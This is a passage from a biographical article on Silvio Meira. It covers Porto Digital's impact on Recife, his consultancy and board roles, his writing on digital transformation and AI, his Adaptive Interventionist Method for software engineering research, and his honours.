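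The founders' main defence is that the district was already in ruins. Meira said in 2011 that companies in the park had restored more than 50,000 square metres of buildings, while many others nearby were still falling down. Almeida's history describes the area as completely abandoned until 2000, which is an exaggeration, since people were living in Pilar. But the port had been declining for decades before the park arrived, and the city was also promoting tourism and nightlife there, so the park can't be responsible for every departure.

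Meira also points to the park's wages, which he says average four times those of Greater Recife. These wages bring the city more spending and tax, but they may also give poor families in the district neighbours who can pay much higher rents. He told de Pierro that Recife still has "immense inequality", but he believes the park has helped by persuading the city to put computing and robotics laboratories in all its municipal schools.

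### Keeping people in Recife

In 2011 Meira estimated that about 2,000 of the park's 6,000 workers had come from outside Recife. He was fairly relaxed about people who left the city. Some had joined Nokia in Finland or Sony in the United States and then sent contracts back to companies in Recife. He thought the city would get much less of this work if everyone stayed.

Retention is still a problem, however. Júlio (2026), in *Pernambuco forma talentos em tecnologia, mas enfrenta desafio de manter profissionais*, reported in November that the state was struggling to keep technology workers in local companies. The complaint differs slightly from the one in 1993, because a programmer can now work for a company in São Paulo or abroad without leaving Recife.

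Lucena told Losada and Gazzi (*Porto Digital mira negócios mais complexos para impulsionar nova fase de crescimento*, 2026) that the park's next phase of growth would depend on entrepreneurship, artificial intelligence, expansion into the interior of the state and closer ties with universities. In June 2026 the park opened an R$18.5 million entrepreneurship centre. The centre aims to train 400 new entrepreneurs and executives and retrain 300 other professionals in its first year (Vitória, *Porto Digital lança plataforma de R$ 18,5 milhões*, 2026).

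## Consultant, board member and writer on technology, 2012–2026

Setting up Porto Digital brought Meira into contact with hundreds of companies. He told de Pierro he had found that he could help with a company's problems without solving them himself. Since retiring from UFPE in 2014, he has worked mainly as a consultant, company director and writer.

### Appointments since 2012

Meira's first appointment of this period was at Harvard's Berkman Center, now the Berkman Klein Center. Garcia and colleagues say he was a fellow there in 2012–2013. *Board of Directors*, a page on the website of CI&T, a software company on whose board he sits, lists him as a "fellow and faculty associate" for 2012–2015. Both can be right if he was a fellow for the first year and then a faculty associate, which is usually a looser affiliation.

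From 2014 to 2017 Meira was an associate professor at the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Fundação Getúlio Vargas (FGV), a private institution known for economics, management and law. The Berkman Klein Center places him at FGV's Center for Technology and Society, which is part of the law school, so this probably refers to the same post.

Ikewai, a business he co-founded at Porto Digital, is slightly older. *Silvio Romero de Lemos Meira*, a profile on the market-data site Zonebourse, dates it to 2010, names Fernando Teco Sodré and Sergio Cavalcanti as the other founders, and classifies it as a venture capital firm. The Berkman Klein Center calls it a "business design and development network" and gives Meira's title as "agent provocateur". Ikewai may well have both helped founders plan their businesses and invested in them.

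His main business since then has been TDS.company (The Digital Strategy Company), a consultancy that he helped found at CESAR and serves as chief scientist. It existed by 2020, when a biography from Enap, Brazil's national school of public administration, mentioned it. In 2021 he told de Pierro that it was a small business and the only place where he still spent time solving concrete problems himself. Its clients ranged from start-ups to the National Confederation of Industry.

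Meira also teaches at CESAR School as an "extraordinary professor". In academic titles, "extraordinary" usually means outside the regular faculty ranks, though Enap translates the title as "outstanding professor". His post is probably part-time.

He also holds a distinguished research fellowship in Kuala Lumpur, at the Asia School of Business. This post is listed in his 2026 biography from CIn-UFPE but not in his biographies from 2020 and 2021, so he probably took it up after 2021. By 2025 he belonged to the Council for Economic and Social Development, which advises Brazil's president on policy but has no power to make it.

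### Company boards

Company documents give only some of the dates of Meira's directorships. The rest come from his biographies, which show that he held a seat in a given year but not when he joined or left the board.

| Organisation | Field | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine Luiza | Retail | Independent director | From between 2017 and 2019; still listed in 2025 |
| CI&T | Software services | Independent director | By 2020; still on the company's website |
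| MRV | Housing construction | Director | By 2020; left by March 2025 |
| Tempest | Cybersecurity | Director | Listed in 2021 |
| BBCE | Electricity trading | Board, then innovation committee | Listed in 2020 and 2021 |
| Capes | Federal agency for postgraduate education | Board member | Listed in 2020 |
| Ânima | Private education | Innovation committee | Listed in 2021 |
| Ypê | Cleaning products | Innovation committee | Listed in 2021 |
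| Zro Bank | Digital banking | Innovation committee | Listed in 2025 |
| Philips Latin America | Electronics | Board member | Before 2017 |

It is uncertain when Meira joined the board of Magazine Luiza, one of Brazil's largest retail chains. Zonebourse gives 2017. Magazine Luiza's *Formulário de Referência* (2020), a yearly disclosure that Brazil requires of listed companies, says shareholders elected him on 27 July 2020 for a second consecutive term. Terms lasted about a year, since the chair, Luiza Helena Trajano, had joined the board in 2005 and was starting her fifteenth, which suggests that Meira's first term began in about 2019.

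The form lists Meira as an independent director and records that the controlling shareholder elected him. A controlling shareholder can elect an independent director, because independence depends on the director's ties to the company and its owners. Meira sat on the committee for strategy, business and digital transformation. The form lists his attendance as 100%, and the board had met 28 times in the previous financial year.

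Meira had left MRV's board by 28 March 2025, but the date he joined cannot be narrowed down. In its *Proposta da Administração* (2025), issued that day, MRV asked shareholders to re-elect all eight sitting directors, the most its statute allows, and Meira was not among them. Shareholders had elected seven of the eight in April 2023, and the board had added Nicola Calicchio in June 2024. Meira may have left by the 2023 election or afterwards, perhaps from the seat that Calicchio filled. CI&T still lists him as a member of MRV's board, but this is out of date.

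### Digitising and transforming

Much of Meira's advice to companies rests on a distinction between digitising a process and transforming it. He told de Pierro that digitising means putting a digital cover on the existing process. Transforming means asking whether the process still makes sense when competitors are digital, and remaking it if it doesn't. A bank that puts its paper loan form on a screen has digitised it. If the bank already holds the customer's information, it could transform the process by dropping the form and making an offer straight away.

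Meira uses manufacturing as an example. He says that Brazilian factory owners who install robots are only digitising the third industrial revolution, though many of them think they are entering the supposed fourth, "Industry 4.0". His idea of Industry 4.0 is an engine that stays connected to its manufacturer after the sale, so that the manufacturer can run the maintenance. The manufacturer then sells a service as well as an engine, which changes its business model.

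He was harsher about shops in a 2021 interview with Carreira, *Qual o papel do líder na transformação digital da sua empresa?*. He said companies that opened an online shop during the pandemic thought they had made a great leap, but they had only reached 1994, when Amazon arrived. He accepted that the online shops were essential. By his figures, online sales rose from 6% of Brazilian retail in 2019 to 11% in 2020. Since 89% of sales still happened elsewhere, a digitised version of the old business may have been enough for many shops for the time being.

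Meira says transformation depends more on how a company makes decisions than on its technology. He cited a study in which digital projects succeeded 68% of the time when decisions took less than an hour, and 18% when they took more than five hours. This doesn't prove that quick decisions cause success, because small, simple projects are easier to decide on and easier to finish.

He also warned that transformation changes who holds power in a company, and that the people who carry it out often lose their place in it. This gives managers a plausible reason to prefer digitising. TDS.company sells advice on transformation, so Meira has a commercial interest in persuading managers that digitising isn't enough.

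### Changing a firm from its edge

Meira uses "edge" in two related senses. When he spoke to Carreira, he used it to mean the people closest to a problem. If leaders don't give them the power to solve it, every request has to go through the top, and nothing is transformed. Garcia and colleagues describe the second sense, "transforming from the edge", in which a company tries radical changes in a small unit away from its main business. A failed experiment then leaves the main business unharmed, and the company can extend a successful one to the rest of its operations.

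Their example is Luizalabs, Magazine Luiza's technology laboratory. They say that for years its main measure of performance was to "try, err and create new possibilities", and that all of the company's revenue eventually passed through the laboratory's technology. They present this as an idea Meira applied as a director of the company.

The dates don't support crediting Meira for Luizalabs. According to Magazine Luiza, André Fatala joined the online shop's technology team in 2010 and soon after 2011 took charge of the research and development unit that became Luizalabs. In 2015 he became the laboratory's director and began to lead development for both the website and the physical stores. Frederico Trajano, who had run the online business from 2000, became chief executive that year. Meira joined the board in 2017 at the earliest, after the laboratory had already become more central to the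 company.

Luizalabs is still a fair example of the idea, and Meira may have influenced its later growth through the strategy committee. He may also have advised the company informally before he became a director, though neither account mentions it. But one success is weak evidence for the general rule, because companies rarely publicise the laboratories they close. A laboratory far from the main business can also easily produce experiments that nobody else in the company uses.

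### Books and essays

Meira had been writing for the general public long before he retired. The Berkman Klein Center describes him as a nationally syndicated columnist and blogger on the social, economic and political effects of information technology. Garcia and colleagues count more than 1,000 such texts.

His first main business book was *Novos Negócios Inovadores de Crescimento Empreendedor no Brasil*, which Casa da Palavra published in October 2013. It is a guide for people starting companies, organized around questions instead of recipes, and is meant to give readers the courage to act in a difficult market.

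*O que é Estratégia?* is more philosophical. Meira wrote it as short numbered propositions, a form he took from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, and left readers to interpret and apply them to their own situation. Its central claim is that strategy is the process of turning aspirations into capabilities. Garcia and colleagues date the book to 2023, but they cite a 2021 newspaper article about its launch. The 2023 date may be that of a new edition.

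In 2021 he gave Carreira an example of the claim. Brazil had a digital strategy in 1995, he said, but never developed the skills to carry it out, so the strategy remained a set of aspirations. Brazil and India had both begun planning for software exports by the early 1990s. By his figures, India exported US$128 billion of software in 2020 and Brazil at most US$2 billion. He blamed poor school connections and a lack of teacher training, and argued that young Brazilians who left school able to code and speak English could work for the whole world. The definition has a weakness, though, because if a plan that fails in execution was never a strategy, nobody can ask whether a strategy was good but badly carried out.

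His later books and papers are mostly about platforms, digital systems on which many companies and customers deal with one another. *Marketing do Futuro* (2024) offers a method for marketing in such markets, and he posted the paper *Everything Platforms* online in February 2025. He had told Carreira the basic idea, that companies would increasingly compete as groups gathered around a platform, with members both cooperating and competing. In his account, the leader has to attract others to the platform and understand network effects, in which each new user makes a service more useful to everyone else. The start is hardest, because the network is empty and nobody has a reason to join.

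Meira calls the setting for all this "phygital", a blend of physical and digital. He adds a social dimension, because people organise themselves through networks. The physical part remains. He told Carreira, for example, that nobody can download a *pão de queijo*, the Brazilian cheese bread.

Two more texts from 2025, both available in TDS.company's online library, deal with artificial intelligence. *Inteligências social, artificial e individual* discusses AI alongside the intelligence of individuals and groups. *The Red Swan of AI in Consulting* is about consulting, Meira's own profession.

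### Views on artificial intelligence

Meira expects AI to develop faster than most companies can plan for. Brazil Journal, a business news site, reported his forecast that AI would reach "the complexity of philosophy" in 800 days. He compared this with the 1,200 years between Linear B, the oldest known Greek writing, and Plato. He warned that executives who waited to see whether AI would succeed would be unable to understand their competitors in three years.

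The article names MRV among his boards, so it probably appeared before March 2025. If so, the 800 days end by June 2027. It will be hard to tell whether he was right, because there is no agreed measure of "the complexity of philosophy". The warning to executives depends only on AI changing faster than a company that waits can catch up.

The risks he names are more ordinary, such as a company using AI trained on biased data and denying people credit because of their colour or address. He told Carreira that many of a company's ideas about how to treat people are now built into its software, so its leaders can't leave the ethical questions to programmers. Garcia and colleagues also report his view that the internet has gone from a "naive" stage to one in which algorithms define and control how people behave.

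Meira sees regulation as a dilemma. He told de Pierro in January 2021 that researchers need the freedom to produce results that may benefit society, while the state has to stop people from using innovations for crime or without ethical principles. He said a programmer can write code that seizes personal data and demands a ransom in bitcoin, or an algorithm that finds cancer in images of lungs. Both use the same programming principle, he said, but the people who use it differ in their ethical education and values.

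This suggests that the law should regulate uses rather than techniques. A law against extortion would stop the ransom without also stopping the cancer research, as a ban on the technique would. But this approach falls short in his own example of credit, where a bank can discriminate unintentionally because its data is biased, and its programmers may not notice. Somebody has to check the results, and Meira did not say who should do it or what should happen to a system that fails.

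Meira argued that people will build whatever is technically possible, so society has to study the consequences, and that the humanities should not be funded only with what is left over from the science budget. He wanted large studies by teams whose members each know one field well.

Meira wants the state to direct innovation as well as restrain it. He told de Pierro that no company plans for a country's long-term future and that Brazil had gone another decade without a strategy for industry, science or technology. He recommended that the government order new technology from companies, as the United States has done for decades, and cited a US$480 million NASA contract that helped SpaceX succeed.

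### The Adaptive Interventionist Method

In his most recent public work, Meira returned to software engineering, his academic field. CIn-UFPE announced him as a keynote speaker at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). The conference was held in Rio de Janeiro from 12 to 18 April 2026, its first edition in Brazil. His subject was the Adaptive Interventionist Method (AIM), a proposal for how researchers should study systems they are also changing.

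According to his abstract, software engineering faces a "foundational crisis". Classical science relies on detached observers who look for universal truths, but software engineers create new situations, and what they learn depends on the context. In action research, researchers help an organisation to change and study what happens. In design science, they build something new and evaluate it. Lean methods test small versions quickly and adjust them. Meira finds these alternatives valuable but says none fully deals with the complexity of phygital settings or with the researcher's ethical responsibility.

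AIM is a repeating cycle of five steps. A study of a new booking system at a clinic might go through them like this:

1. **Modelling:** the researchers describe how patients, staff and software affect one another.
2. **Intervention:** they introduce the new system.
3. **Embedded observation:** they work inside the clinic and watch how people use it.
4. **Multi-dimensional evaluation:** they measure waiting times, but also costs, staff workload and whether patients without smartphones lose out.
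5. **Adaptive theorisation:** they revise their explanation and begin again with a better model.

Ethics is a design requirement from the start. Before switching the system on, the researchers in this example would have to make sure that patients without smartphones could still book.

Meira is right that people change how they work when they get new software, so what researchers set out to measure may be different by the end of the study. But intervening doesn't in itself make classical methods unsuitable. Doctors also change what they study, and they test treatments with randomised trials. Researchers could test the booking system the same way, by introducing it at some clinics first and comparing them with the rest.

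The abstract calls AIM "pragmatically validated", but the only evidence it offers is a "bootstrapping" procedure, in which researchers apply the method and improve it as they go. It describes no completed project and gives no results. Bootstrapping can help refine a method and show that it is usable, but it can't show that AIM works better than action research, because all the judgements come from researchers using AIM. A stronger test would have outsiders compare the results of teams using each approach on similar projects.

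### Honours

Garcia and colleagues give the fullest list of Meira's honours. The reasons given below for the honours follow their descriptions, and the awarding bodies may have worded them differently.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | National Order of Scientific Merit | Presidency of Brazil | Contributions to science and technology |
| 2001 | Order of Rio Branco | Foreign ministry | Meritorious service and civic virtue |
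| 2007 | Order of Merit of Guararapes | State of Pernambuco | Service to the state |
| 2008 | Knowledge Medal | Ministry of Development, Industry and Foreign Trade | Contributions to science, technology and innovation |
| 2010 or 2011 | Economic personality of the year | *O Globo* | Effect on the economy, especially through Porto Digital |
| 2021 | Newton Faller Prize | SBC | Contributions to science and society |
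| 2021 | Honorary academician | Pernambuco Academy of Sciences | Contribution to science in the state |
| 2023 | Eminent Engineer of the Year | Instituto de Engenharia | Contributions to Brazilian engineering |

Biographies usually date his award from the newspaper *O Globo* to 2011, but the notice that Garcia and colleagues cite for it appeared on CIn's website on 16 December 2010. The newspaper probably chose him in late 2010 and presented the award the following year. The magazine *Época* listed him among the 100 most influential Brazilians in 2007, and the magazine *Galileu* listed him among the 100 most influential Brazilians on the web in 2013.

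The Newton Faller Prize came from a society that Meira had helped found and once led, so its members knew his work firsthand. The Instituto de Engenharia had less connection with him. Garcia and colleagues interpret its 2023 award as recognition more for the institutions he built than for any algorithm.
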